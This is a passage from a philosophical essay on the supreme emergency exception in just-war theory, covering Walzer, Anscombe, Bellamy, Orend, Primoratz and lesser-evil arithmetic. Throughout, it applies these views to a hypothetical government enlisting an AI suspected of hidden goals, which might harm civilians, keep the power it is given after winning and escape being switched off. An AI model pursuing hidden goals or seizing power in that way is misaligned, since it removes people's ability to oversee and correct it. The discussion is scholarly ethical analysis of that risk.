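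An absolutist can reply that what leaders will do under pressure is no evidence of what is morally permitted. The complaint about irresponsibility is more serious, but a duty to protect people does not permit every means of protecting them. A bodyguard, for example, may not shoot bystanders to save his client. And the prohibition exists for the sake of the people a leader would kill, so an absolutist need not be concerned with the leader's moral purity.

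Others argue that a community can't save itself by murder without destroying the principles that make it worth defending. Stimson (2026), in *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, a lecture to an American conservative think tank, argued that if a nation can survive only by destroying those principles, its victory is indistinguishable from defeat. This turns Walzer's concern for a community's deepest values against his own exception. But it is not convincing when defeat means massacre, because a nation can recover its principles after doing something terrible only if its people are still alive. The absolutist does better to admit that refusing any exception may allow a massacre, and to insist that a government is still not entitled to save its people by killing other innocent people.

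### Bellamy's four objections

The international relations scholar Alex Bellamy thinks that leaders never have to choose between killing civilians and losing everything. In his 2004 article *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, he objects that the exception contradicts Walzer's own theory of rights, weakens the protection of civilians, relies on false history and is bad strategy.

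Earlier critics had called Walzer inconsistent, but Bellamy identifies the exact point of conflict. Walzer holds that people lose their immunity only through their own acts, yet in a supreme emergency he allows attacks on German civilians because of what the German army is about to do. Their immunity then looks less like a right than a privilege, which the other side grants only until the danger to itself becomes too great.

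Walzer answers that the civilians keep their rights and Britain overrides them. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, goes further and argues that a supreme emergency needs no new rules, because it is just one important example of a situation where violating many people's rights can be justified. The distinction between losing a right and having it overridden answers the charge of contradiction, but it offers little to the civilians, who die either way, and Bellamy doubts that it makes any practical difference.

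Bellamy also objects that nobody can tell until afterwards whether the killing achieved anything, so the doctrine cannot guide a leader at the time. If this were a good objection, it would count equally against proportionality, which Bellamy relies on heavily and which also requires leaders to act on what they expect to happen.

Bellamy worries that an exception would weaken civilian immunity, and he starts with the law. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 do not make the protection of civilians depend on military necessity. When he was writing, the leaders of almost a hundred states could have faced charges at the International Criminal Court for ordering attacks on civilians, whatever their reasons. He also fears that an exception would encourage abuse. Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s had some reason to believe that defeat would bring massacre and expulsion, and could have invoked Walzer's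 doctrine to justify what they did to their neighbours. Bellamy does not find that argument very plausible, but he thinks the doctrine allows them to make it.

Bellamy worries that a philosopher's exception could encourage governments to kill civilians. Waldron's reading partly addresses this because it allows no exception in law. Walzer's detached-observer test would exclude some sincere but mistaken fears, but a leader is unlikely to consult such an observer during a war. Bellamy's worry is therefore reasonable, although he gives no evidence that such an exception has had this effect on any government.

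### Whether Britain had a choice

Bellamy's third objection concerns the example on which Walzer's case depends, Britain in 1940. Britain had substantial help from Australia, Canada, India and other parts of the Commonwealth, so it did not stand alone. The emergency did not force the idea of bombing cities on Britain either. In 1918 the chief of the air staff, Frederick Sykes, had recommended wholesale bombing of crowded industrial centres to destroy the workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the Royal Air Force between the wars, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy army and the air force's was to defeat the enemy nation.

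Wing Commander John Slessor belonged to another school of thought. Between 1931 and 1934 he told students at the Army Staff College that aircraft would be more useful against supply lines, communications and headquarters, and in close support of troops. American aircraft attacked German supply lines to great effect before the Normandy landings in 1944. Bellamy concludes that British ministers had so few options because the air force had decided twenty years earlier that civilians were legitimate targets.

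This explains why Britain had few alternatives in late 1940, but it does not show that Britain had good ones. By then the Germans had driven the British army out of France, so there were no British troops there for aircraft to support. Bomber crews seldom dropped their bombs within five miles of a target, so they would also have struggled to cut a railway line. A government has to choose from the options it has, even if its predecessors should have left it better ones. Still, Bellamy has found a weakness in the plea of necessity, because leaders who neglect every other defence for two decades share the blame when only a terrible one is left.

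Bellamy's strategic objection is that bombing cities does not stop an army. It diverts bombs from the enemy's forces, and attacks on civilians in the Second World War seem to have strengthened their morale instead of breaking it. German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944. Britain escaped the danger of 1940 and 1941 because the German air force failed to win control of British skies, not because of the raids on German cities. Bellamy finds it difficult to think of any war won by killing civilians.

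German industry grew despite the bombing, but the production figures do not show how much faster it would have grown without it. Anscombe, who fiercely condemned the bombing of Hiroshima, accepted that it probably averted an invasion. More importantly, an argument from strategy cannot support an absolute rule against killing civilians, because it fails whenever killing them would work. Walzer could accept all of Bellamy's evidence and still keep the principle behind his exception. If there is always another reasonable chance of avoiding the evil, nobody is ever permitted to use the exception, but that does not refute the principle.

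### How much harm proportionality allows

Bellamy agrees with Orend that leaders should not have to fight under all the usual restrictions in a supreme emergency. He would keep the ban on deliberately attacking civilians but relax the limits on killing them as a side effect. Pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, even though more of their bombs would go astray, and commanders could send more aircraft to make up for the inaccuracy. Soldiers would not have to check whether civilians were present before firing, and their commanders could tell them to treat anyone they were unsure about as a combatant. Even small nuclear weapons might be permissible against concentrations of troops, but burning down city centres would remain forbidden.

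This goes well beyond what Walzer allows outside an emergency, since he expects soldiers to take extra risks to spare civilians. Anscombe would reject much of it too. She accepts that an army attacking munitions factories as carefully as it can will kill some innocent people without committing murder, but she adds that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". A Dutch correspondent had written to her that British aircraft bombed the dykes of Zeeland and drowned hundreds of civilians. She explains the bombing as an attempt to trap some fleeing German soldiers, and she thought the complaint had some merit. She says that if an army can reach its target only by attacking something that contains large numbers of innocent people, it cannot claim that they died by accident.

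Bellamy admits he cannot prove his rules would save any civilian lives, but he thinks it likely because they rule out some of the most reckless bombing. He also points to the cycle of attack and revenge that starts once one side bombs cities. He suggests that Dresden might never have been destroyed if Britain had kept the prohibition in 1940.

Walzer speaks of supreme emergencies and dirty hands only when a community has to kill innocent people on purpose. Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, doubts that intention can matter so much. He argues that leaders are already in a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something they know will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. He concludes that if supreme emergencies exist at all, every justifiable war is one. He takes no position on whether any war is justifiable.

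Defenders of double effect can reply that a crew bombing a factory would be glad to learn that the neighbours had all left, whereas a crew bombing a city to break morale would have failed if the residents had left. The difference is real, but it matters least when a government expects thousands of deaths and proceeds anyway, and those are the cases where Bellamy relies on it most.

If Neu is right, absolutists must either forbid foreseen killing as well, which would rule out almost every war, or explain why they make allowances for one kind of killing and never for the other. Anscombe rejected pacifism as both false and harmful. She thought it harmful because people who believe that all war is evil but unavoidable conclude that once they are in a war they may as well "go the whole hog". She compared them to a swindler who says that absolute honesty would mean owning no property, and carries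 on cheating.

### Who is entitled to the exception

Some critics ask why Walzer grants the exception to states. Lowy, in *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*, notes that the danger in Walzer's doctrine has to threaten an established polity, such as a state. Coady (2004), in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, defines terrorism by its method, as organised violence against "noncombatants or innocents" or their property for political purposes (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*). States can do this as easily as liberation movements can.

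Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, applies a similar definition to the British bombing before 1942. The raids were serious, deliberate violence that served a political aim, the defence of Britain, and they struck a limited number of people to influence a larger population and its leaders. By this definition they were terrorism, which Walzer condemns without qualification.

A defender of Walzer can remove the inconsistency by extending the exception to stateless peoples, so Coady's and Nathanson's argument does not establish that nobody may use it. A critic who wants to defend absolutism must also argue that offering it to everyone would be intolerable, perhaps because so many armed groups believe that their people face destruction. Primoratz, who wants a narrower exception than Walzer's, finds both Coady's and Nathanson's alternatives unattractive.

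The philosopher Daniel Statman raises a different difficulty in *Supreme Emergencies Revisited* (2006). If the exception were about choosing the lesser evil, the number of people on each side should matter. Yet most people would choose to save their own community from an enemy nation even if their community was very small and most people in the enemy nation were innocent. Statman concludes that if any framework can justify the exception, it is self-defence.

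That condition is doubtful, because self-defence normally permits force against attackers, and the families living around a German factory were not attacking anyone. A defender can include them only by treating the whole enemy nation as a single attacker. Anscombe had mocked this kind of thinking in wartime propaganda, saying she was not sure how children and old people fitted into the story but supposed they must have cheered up the munitions workers.

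One problem with the exception is that some members of the community it protects may not want to preserve its way of life. Sorell (2013), in *Walzer on Community and Emergency*, points out that Walzer extends the right to fight for survival to illiberal regimes, provided that they avoid murder, slavery and serious official coercion. Such a regime may favour one religion or nationality over others. Sorell finds Walzer's position unacceptable because he thinks Walzer is far too sympathetic to people's attachment to ways of life, even highly illiberal ones.

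Sorell's objection is strongest when a minority would be no worse off under the enemy. Its members have little reason to accept that the government may kill foreigners to preserve customs that give them lower status. The objection is much weaker if the enemy intends to massacre everyone, because the minority would die too. It therefore counts against an exception to preserve a way of life, but much less against one to prevent genocide.

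### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV questioned just-war theory as a whole, the framework for this argument. In paragraph 192 of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is mainly about artificial intelligence, he writes that the theory, which people have too often used to justify any kind of war, is "now outdated". He adds that this is "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He later told journalists that the theory dates from centuries when nobody could have imagined modern weapons.

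Some commentators took this as a conversion to pacifism, but the Catholic theologian Winright (2026) argues against that reading in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*. The Catechism of the Catholic Church lists strict conditions for legitimate defence and calls them the traditional elements of just-war doctrine, so Leo keeps these conditions when he keeps the right to self-defence. Elsewhere in the encyclical he uses several of them, including last resort, proportionality and the rule that those who choose targets must not confuse combatants with noncombatants.

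Winright also denies that abuse discredits the theory. He quotes the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, who said of the violations committed in the Second World War that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force when people break them. This is a good reply to the charge that politicians misuse the theory. It is a less complete reply to Leo's point about weapons, since no large modern war might be able to meet a condition such as proportionality. Anscombe had rejected the related claim that people grow more murderous as their weapons improve. She observed that Henry V massacred far more civilians than Napoleon did, with much cruder weapons.

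Leo's criticism does not support an exception for supreme emergencies, because he wants to narrow the permission to use force and Walzer's exception widens it. In June Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, told a meeting of cardinals that destroying entire cities can never count as proportionate defence, according to Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*. By November the Church was reviewing its just-war doctrine, and Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?*, described its task as finding a successor theory better suited to modern war.

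### An absolutist's verdict on the working case

None of these philosophers discusses enlisting a suspect AI, so any verdict on the working case must be inferred from their principles. Anscombe's prohibition does not forbid enlisting the AI as such, because the government only foresees that the AI might hurt innocent people, and its plan would work just as well without that harm.

An absolutist could still object to the contents of the plan. If the AI proposed to cut off water to the rival's cities until enough people died to force a surrender, approving the plan would be murder, even though no human carried it out. The case is harder if the government does not know what the AI will do. Ministers who avoided asking because they preferred not to know would be guilty of the unscrupulousness that Anscombe describes, while those who questioned the evaluators closely and imposed every limit they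 could would have a better defence. Anscombe does not say how much inquiry is enough, or how likely the deaths must be before taking the risk becomes a crime.

Bellamy's generous limits would help the government less than they seem to. He accepts large numbers of civilian deaths because they are side effects of attacks on important military targets. If the AI killed people in pursuit of its own hidden goals, their deaths would not be a side effect of attacking the enemy. Bellamy's history of the air force is also a reason to ask why the state has no other defence. If its leaders spent years building the AI and let its other defences decay, they would bear some responsibility for the lack of alternatives.

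*Magnifica Humanitas* contains a different prohibition that applies more directly. In paragraph 198, Leo writes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. If this rule is absolute, the government may not let the AI act without a person approving each step, even if the evaluators had proved the AI's goals harmless.

Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, accepts that people must make lethal decisions. But he argues that democracies that gave up military AI altogether would expose vulnerable people to enemies with fewer scruples. On his view, the state could use the AI's analysis while its officers decided on each attack. That compromise is impossible in the working case because waiting for human approval would make the plan too slow. An absolutist who accepted Leo's rule would have to reject the plan,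 even if the state fell as a result.

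## Intermediate views: moral tragedy, dirty hands and a narrower exception

Some philosophers think that a government that can save its people only by committing a crime is in a harder position than either absolutists or their opponents admit. Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that a leader may have to commit the crime and is still guilty of it. Orend (2005) argues in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?* that every option is wrong, so others can at most excuse what the leader does. Primoratz believes that killing civilians can be justified, but in far fewer cases than Walzer allows.

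### Guilt for doing the right thing

Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader says his hands are filthy up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer thinks nobody can. He argues that an act of government may have exactly the right consequences and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

In one of Walzer's cases, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. He goes to the colony's capital to open negotiations and finds that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, timed to explode within twenty-four hours. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He gives the order, even though he believes torture is always wrong and angrily said so throughout his campaign. Walzer thinks the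 politician has committed a moral crime, and that his willingness to bear the guilt is the only evidence he can offer both that he is good enough for politics and that he is not too good for it.

In the other, less dramatic case, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer thinks the candidate's supporters will hope he makes the deal, and will want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it.

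Utilitarians can explain the guilt differently. On their view, guilt is useful because it makes people break moral rules less often, but someone who breaks a rule for good reasons is not really guilty. Walzer replies that anyone who accepted this explanation would probably stop feeling guilty. He compares two members of a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so that no man knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the trick spares innocent men a bad feeling. But a man who seriously believed the prisoner was innocent, and took part for some overriding political reason, could take no comfort from the blanks. The comparison shows that people do not experience this kind of guilt as a useful illusion, although a utilitarian can still say they are mistaken.

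Walzer also wants the guilt to have an effect outside the leader's mind. He distrusts the picture he finds in the German sociologist Max Weber of a statesman who does terrible things and suffers for them in private, because such a man decides his own penalty and may be a hypocrite. He prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and then accept execution. A penalty makes people look closely at the crime and confirms that it was one. It also ends the guilt, which Walzer thinks matters because nobody should want rulers who believe they have lost their souls. Politicians break moral rules without knowing whether they will get the results they hope for, and a severe penalty discourages them from doing it too quickly or too often. But Walzer admits that in most cases of dirty hands "no one provides the punishment".

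### The treatment of Arthur Harris

Air Marshal Arthur Harris directed the bombing of Germany from February 1942 until the end of the war, and resisted every attempt to use his aircraft for anything else. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) considers whether Britain assigned blame for the bombing by declining to honour him. Drawing on the historian Angus Calder, he reports that Churchill and his colleagues recoiled from the bombing once it was over. Unlike other well-known commanders, Harris did not receive a peerage, and he later left resentfully for Rhodesia. When Walzer was writing, a plaque in Westminster Abbey named the fighter pilots who had died in the war, but the bomber crews had none, although far more of them had died.

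Walzer acknowledges that Harris is an awkward example. He thinks the bombing became indefensible once the immediate threat from Hitler's early victories had passed, so Harris and Churchill faced no dilemma and should have stopped. Walzer uses the case because British leaders seem to have thought the bombing was both necessary and ugly. He also finds the refusal to honour Harris cruel, because Harris had done what his government wanted, while Churchill, who bore the final responsibility, escaped the same treatment. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to tell the country what its survival had cost morally, and to praise the crews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done. Since Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, Walzer thinks that refusing to honour Harris at least went a small way towards restoring Britain's commitment to the rules of war.

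Orend considers the treatment of Harris unfair and merely symbolic, since many others took part in the bombing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* contains a related objection. Several theorists, including David Archard and Martin Hollis, argue that citizens share the guilt when a democratic government gets its hands dirty on their behalf. If so, it is hypocritical for the public to enjoy the benefits and shun one man. This claim is too broad, because some citizens would have opposed the crime. But those who wanted it are poorly placed to condemn the person who carried it out.

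Another weakness of the snub is that nobody explained it. A penalty can remind people of a rule only if they know which rule the offender broke, and the absence of a peerage could have meant embarrassment or ingratitude as easily as moral judgment.

### Whether an act can be both right and wrong

Walzer says that in a supreme emergency "we say yes and no, right and wrong". The philosopher Kai Nielsen calls this a conceptual confusion. He holds that a leader who must choose between two evils should choose the lesser, and that she may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty.

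The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to remove the contradiction. One holds that the act is morally wrong, but that necessity is a different kind of reason and sometimes outweighs morality. Another appeals to the special duties of a political leader. The difficulty is that the duties of a role normally give way in an emergency. A doctor must usually keep a patient's secrets, for example, but may reveal one to save a life. In Walzer's cases, the duty of the role prevails and the more basic rule against killing the innocent gives way.

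Primoratz offers a simpler solution. He treats dirty hands as an ordinary conflict between two moral requirements, one weightier than the other. The leader who follows the weightier one does what he ought to do overall, but his act remains wrong in one respect, and he has reason to regret it. This view involves no contradiction, and it allows that he may owe the victims something. Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations.

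This answers Nielsen but gives up some of what Walzer wanted. Walzer calls leaders who kill the innocent in an emergency murderers, "though in a good cause", and regret and reparations seem a mild response to murder. The charge of incoherence therefore has some force against his strongest language, but much less against the idea that a justified act can leave its victims with a serious claim.

Walzer has also become stricter about when leaders may dirty their hands. In 1973 he thought winning an important election was reason enough, but in his later essay "Emergency Ethics" he accepts only a threat to the community's continued existence. Coleman, who thinks emergencies need no special rules, argues that leaders need not dirty their hands any more in an emergency than in the rest of war.

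### Orend's moral tragedy

Orend starts from a case in which an attacker tries to murder a man, who seizes an innocent bystander and uses her as a shield. The man has no right to do this, and Orend thinks that if she dies, he is almost as responsible as the attacker. But if he acted out of mortal terror, others might excuse him.

Orend thinks a country in a supreme emergency faces a moral tragedy, meaning a situation in which every available option involves a severe moral violation. The country commits murder if it attacks the enemy's civilians, and fails to protect its own civilians from being murdered if it does not. Walzer also thinks the leader does wrong, but he thinks there is something the leader ought to do. For Orend, no option is the one the leader ought to choose, and he denies that anyone has a right to do wrong or a duty to violate a duty. He thinks a country that kills civilians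 simply acts wrongly, though extreme duress may excuse it.

The pacifist philosopher Nicholas Parkin applies the same idea to war itself. He argues that waging war to prevent a great disaster is never justified, but that failing to prevent the disaster is not justified either. Abal, who argues against this view, points out that it conflicts with the assumption, which most pacifists share with just-war theorists, that staying out of a war is justified when waging it is not.

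Orend's argument is weakest in its appeal to duress. Primoratz observes that governments decide on large-scale attacks in committees, where ministers and officers have time to compare the alternatives. The records of the British bombing campaign show deliberate choices rather than panic. Sandin adds that countries, unlike individuals, have no survival instincts, and that frightened individuals might prefer to flee.

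Orend could drop the appeal to terror and say that nobody should blame leaders who had only wrong options. But this would equally excuse a leader who surrendered and one who bombed a city, so it would not help a government choose between surrendering and bombing.

Because morality provides no answer, Orend offers five rules of prudence for a country that is going to fight for its life anyway:

- **Last resort.** The country should first try everything that the ordinary rules of war allow, such as conscription or a retreat from the border that puts distance between its people and the aggressor.
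- **Publicity.** It should declare what extreme measures it intends to take, which might make the aggressor hesitate.
- **Appeal to the international community.** It should call for rescue, as a person under attack would shout for help, but should not count on receiving it.
- **Right intention.** It should aim at survival, and not at revenge or at taking others down with it.
- **Reasonable probability of success.** It should ask whether the measure will stop the danger, how the aggressor will respond, and whether it could withstand that response.

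Orend considers the rule about success the most important. He asks how killing civilians would stop an army and suggests that even a small weapon of mass destruction aimed at the front line would make more sense.

Sandin finds the rules sensible but denies that they are prudential, with one exception. A country concerned only with its survival would keep its plans secret if announcing them would help its targets escape or prepare. It might do better to appeal privately to a powerful neighbour or to its enemy's enemy than to the whole world. If its only hope was a measure with a tiny chance of success, it would take that chance. And once it knew that it was in a supreme emergency, the rule of last resort would add nothing, because its other options would already have gone. The exception is right intention, which seems to Sandin to be plainly a rule of prudence. He suspects that the others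 are "backdoor morality", and thinks that as moral rules they amount to weighing good consequences against bad ones.

Orend has a partial reply, which is that a hopeless attack may provoke retaliation and leave a country worse off. But this does not apply to a country that expects to be annihilated whatever it does. Such a country would lose nothing by killing thousands of foreigners for a minute chance of survival, and the reason it should not do so is that the foreigners' lives matter.

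Orend rejects trials and public shaming after the war. He says that if the country survives, it owes its citizens and the rest of the world a full public account of what it did and why.

### Primoratz's moral disaster

Primoratz keeps the structure of Walzer's exception but makes it much harder to invoke. A government may deliberately attack civilians only to prevent a moral disaster, which he defines as the extermination of an entire people or its ethnic cleansing from its land. The danger must be imminent, and the attacks must be the only way to avert it. The government must have very strong reasons to believe that the attacks will work and that nothing else will.

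Primoratz's list of dangers is shorter than Walzer's. He leaves out threats to morality itself because he cannot imagine human life without any morality. Even in Nazi and Soviet camps, he points out, prisoners and guards went on making moral judgments. He also leaves out the loss of a state's independence, which he thinks could never justify killing civilians on a large scale, and enslavement, since people would prefer it to extermination and can always hope for freedom. But he adds ethnic cleansing, which Walzer does not discuss. He argues that a people needs a homeland to maintain its institutions and way of life, so expelling it can end its existence as a people almost as effectively as killing everyone.

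Primoratz counts the expulsion of a people as a disaster but not its enslavement, and this distinction is hard to defend. Exiles can hope to return, just as slaves can hope for freedom, and several generations of slavery could destroy a way of life as thoroughly as exile.

Primoratz's demand for evidence narrows the exception even more than his definition does. He objects that Walzer's wager gives full weight to the horror of the threat but too little to the horror of killing innocent people, and he refuses to let a government gamble with their lives. He has elsewhere condemned the bombing of German cities as indefensible, and in his article he names no historical case that would meet his conditions. He accepts that his view is only just short of absolutism.

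Primoratz argues that the risk of encouraging abuse becomes a weaker objection to any exception as the harm from keeping the rule grows. A people about to be exterminated has little reason to accept its fate merely because other governments might misuse the exception.

### The working case

Applying these views to a suspect AI again means extending them beyond the cases their authors had in mind.

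Leaders have dirty hands only if they do something wrong, and the government does not plan to kill innocent people. But Walzer's 1973 essay describes a moral worry that fits the case. A candidate in the essay may fear that making a corrupt deal now will prevent him from doing any good later, and may not feel entitled to take that risk with a future that also belongs to others. The government would be taking a similar risk with the future of its own citizens and of foreigners who have no say in the decision. If exposing them to that danger wrongs them, the leader would owe them something even if the AI turned out to be harmless. Walzer rejects the idea that a good outcome clears someone who gambled, since history "has no powers of absolution". But his account of guilt does not settle whether the government should take the risk.

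On Orend's view, the government could claim to face a tragedy only if defeat meant widespread massacre or enslavement. Its excuse would be weak, because it has had time to consult its general staff and evaluators and is not acting in blind terror. His rule of last resort would require it to find out what terms the enemy would accept, and his rule about success would require it to ask both whether the AI could defeat the enemy and what the AI would do afterwards.

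Publicity would cause the trouble that Sandin predicts. An announcement would invite the enemy to attack the data centres, and might reveal to the AI that its developers suspected it. A purely prudent government would therefore keep quiet, and it would also ignore any danger to foreigners that did not affect its own chances. Sandin's example of a secret appeal to the enemy's enemy closely resembles the plan.

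Whether Primoratz's exception applies depends on what "destroy" means here. If the enemy intends only to end the state's independence, it does not apply. If the enemy intends to exterminate or expel the population, the government still needs very strong reasons to believe that the AI will save them. If the evaluators' suspicion is right and the AI has hidden goals, it might harm people outside the war, and it might also fail to carry out the rescue it has promised. A plan that would "probably" work, offered by an AI whose aims nobody can establish, does not meet his standard.

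But Primoratz set that standard for deliberately killing civilians, and a government that only risks harming them might need less evidence. How much less depends on how many people the AI could harm and how badly, which the evaluators cannot say.

### When nobody can hold the leader to account

Walzer wants the guilty leader to suffer some penalty after the emergency, and Orend wants the country to explain itself. Britain was able to do such things after Germany's defeat because its institutions had survived. Walzer recalls that voters removed Churchill from office in July 1945. They could have used that vote to punish him for the bombing, though they did not.

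Suppose instead that the AI wins the war and keeps the power the government gave it. The leader might feel deep remorse, but Walzer trusted that part of the penalty least, because the guilty person decides how much to suffer. People could still learn the truth through disclosure, but they could no longer use it to remove the government or reverse its decision. Courts might be unable to try anyone without the AI's permission, and if the AI had killed most of the population, there might be no courts.

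The leader would therefore escape accountability in the outcome where he had most to answer for. If the AI proved loyal, the state would survive and could investigate or punish him, though a grateful public might not want to. If it proved disloyal, the public would be unable to punish him. The prospect of punishment, which Walzer relied on to stop leaders from breaking moral rules too easily, could not discourage him from taking the worst risk.

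The leader's duty to repair the damage would likewise be harder to fulfil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a politician who pleads necessity should also try to change the circumstances that forced the choice, so that it is unlikely to arise again. A government that had lost the power to switch off the AI might be unable to do this.

None of this proves that using the AI would be wrong. If the alternative is certain massacre, its victims could not hold anyone to account either. But a leader could not defend the decision by promising to answer for it later, because he could not know that anyone would be able to hold him to that promise. This is less of a problem for Primoratz's conditions, because the government has to meet them before it acts.

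## Justifying the lesser evil without appeal to community

Walzer, Orend and Primoratz judge the hardest cases by what would happen to a state or a people. Other philosophers rely on lesser-evil justifications, which give neither any special status. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) hold that anyone, whether a head of government or a passer-by, has such a justification when the harm he can prevent is great enough compared with the stringency of the rights he would have to infringe.

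### The rule and an example

The principle can be written as a rule. Let P be the harm that an act would prevent, and H the harm it would inflict on people who are not liable to suffer it. The agent may act only if

P > k × H

where k is a number greater than 1. The multiplier reflects the idea that harming people is harder to justify than failing to save them. If k were 1, anyone could kill 100 people to save 101. It is larger when the agent intends the harm than when he merely foresees it. Nobody has established the right values, so the ones used here, 4 for foreseen harm and 100 for intended harm, are only illustrations.

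Suppose a flooding river is about to drown 1,200 people in a city. The government can open a sluice and send the water into a valley, where it will drown 200 people who cannot get out in time. The government would prefer the valley to be empty, so the harm is foreseen but not intended, and k is 4. Opening the sluice must therefore save more than 4 × 200 = 800 people. It will save 1,200, so the government may open it.

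Suppose an enemy commander has mined the city's dam, and the only way to stop him is to make him give in by killing 200 civilians in his home town. The numbers are the same, but here the deaths are the means of stopping him, so k is 100. The government would have to save more than 20,000 people to justify the killing, so the rule forbids it.

An act that passes the test must also be necessary. If a second sluice would save the city and drown only five people, the government must use that one.

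The rule explains why states are permitted more than individuals, a point Walzer was unsure about. A person acting only to save himself always fails the test, because one life is never more than k times another. A government can pass it because it is trying to save many people, and so can a private citizen who could save as many. This also greatly weakens Toner's objection that an exception for communities must extend to individuals.

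Walzer rejected arithmetic of this kind partly because it would let a large nation kill more people in its own defence than a small one, and the rule does have that result. A defender can reply that the people in the valley are owed a reason for their deaths, and that the number of lives saved is a better reason than the value of somebody else's way of life. The rule is also much stricter than the arithmetic Walzer had in mind. With k at 100, deliberately killing his imaginary 278,966 civilians would have to save almost 28 million people.

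The rule is harder to apply when the harms differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the question of whether one may cause an innocent person's death to spare a million people a headache. Losing national independence raises a similar difficulty. Under this rule it matters only for its effects on people, and there is no agreed way to convert those effects into a number of deaths.

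### The trolley

Philosophers usually test the principle on a runaway trolley. In Philippa Foot's original case, a driver whose brakes have failed can either run over five people or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think he may steer, but not that a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible, whereas the surgeon has to choose between killing one person and letting five die.

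Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes how Judith Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander next to a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he only lets the five die, as the surgeon would. Yet most people still think he may turn the trolley.

Thomson later changed her mind. She imagined a switch that could also send the trolley towards the bystander himself. She argued that he may not sacrifice the workman on the side track when he could sacrifice himself instead, and that he may leave the switch alone, since nobody is obliged to die for five strangers. She concluded that a bystander who cannot turn the trolley towards himself may not turn it towards the workman either. Few of the philosophers discussed here accept that conclusion, and Kamm tries to defend something like Thomson's earlier position. But the argument is difficult for any leader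 who proposes to save his own side by sacrificing other people.

A person can also think that the bystander may turn the trolley without thinking that he must. Kamm suggests that the driver, who will otherwise kill five people, might have a duty to turn it, while the bystander is only permitted to.

She also thinks that how harm comes about can matter even when nobody intends it. In her view, the driver may steer the trolley towards one person, but may not stop it with a bomb if a fragment would kill someone nearby. Foot had made a similar point about a gas that would cure five patients but kill a sixth who could not be moved. One difference is that steering redirects an existing danger, while the bomb and the gas create a new one. If that is what matters, a single value of k for all foreseen harm is too crude. Enlisting a suspect AI looks more like setting off the bomb, because the AI's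 hidden goals endanger far fewer people until somebody gives it the power to pursue them.

### Whether one must choose the lesser evil

Most non-consequentialist philosophers treat acting on a lesser-evil justification as optional. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), Helen Frowe argues that it is required in almost every case, including that of the bystander who can turn the trolley.

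She argues from three premises that the bystander must turn the trolley. First, a person must minimise harm to others when he can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost. Second, turning the trolley would not violate the workman's rights, because a justified infringement is not a violation. Third, the bystander can turn it without unreasonable cost to himself.

Critics have disputed every step of Frowe's argument. Thomson's later view implies that turning the trolley does violate the workman's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman argue that becoming a killer is itself a burden that nobody should have to bear. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept Frowe's answers to both objections but dispute her first premise.

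They begin with Frowe's concession that the reasons to prevent the harm and the reasons to respect the right will sometimes be exactly balanced, and that the agent may then do either. So the premise must be amended to require a person to minimise harm when the reasons for doing so *outweigh* the reasons against. Frowe can accept this if exact balance is rare. If saving five lives exactly balanced the workman's right, saving five lives and a sixth person's leg would create a duty to minimise harm.

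Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the reasons are more often roughly balanced. They compare someone choosing between two nearly identical law firms with someone torn between corporate law and philosophy. A slightly higher salary settles the choice between the firms but not the choice between careers, because the attractions of law and philosophy are too different for a small improvement in one to be decisive. They think saving lives and respecting a right not to be killed are like the two careers. An extra person on the track strengthens the case for turning the trolley without making turning it a duty.

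On their model, an optional infringement eventually becomes compulsory. If saving N lives is enough to permit it, saving more than M times N lives requires it, where N and M are both greater than 1. In their example, M is 5, so if the bystander may turn the trolley once it would save three people, he need not do so unless it would save more than fifteen. Pushing a man in front of the trolley would use him as a means, so N might be 100, and pushing him would be optional up to 500. The more stringent the right, the wider the range of numbers over which a person may decline to infringe it.

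In the flood example, the threshold for opening the sluice was 800 lives. On Frowe's view, the government must open it to save 1,200. If M is 5, the duty begins only above 4,000 lives, so the government may leave the sluice shut if it cannot bring itself to drown the valley. If 5,000 people lived in the city, both views would require the government to open the sluice.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that their account of the balance is at least as plausible as Frowe's. That is enough to block her argument, because she assumes the opposite without defending it. Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, also rejects her first premise and adds an independent argument, first made by Kamm, that the bystander may leave the trolley alone. Gordon-Solmon (2023), in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, offers a way to resist even the amended premise.

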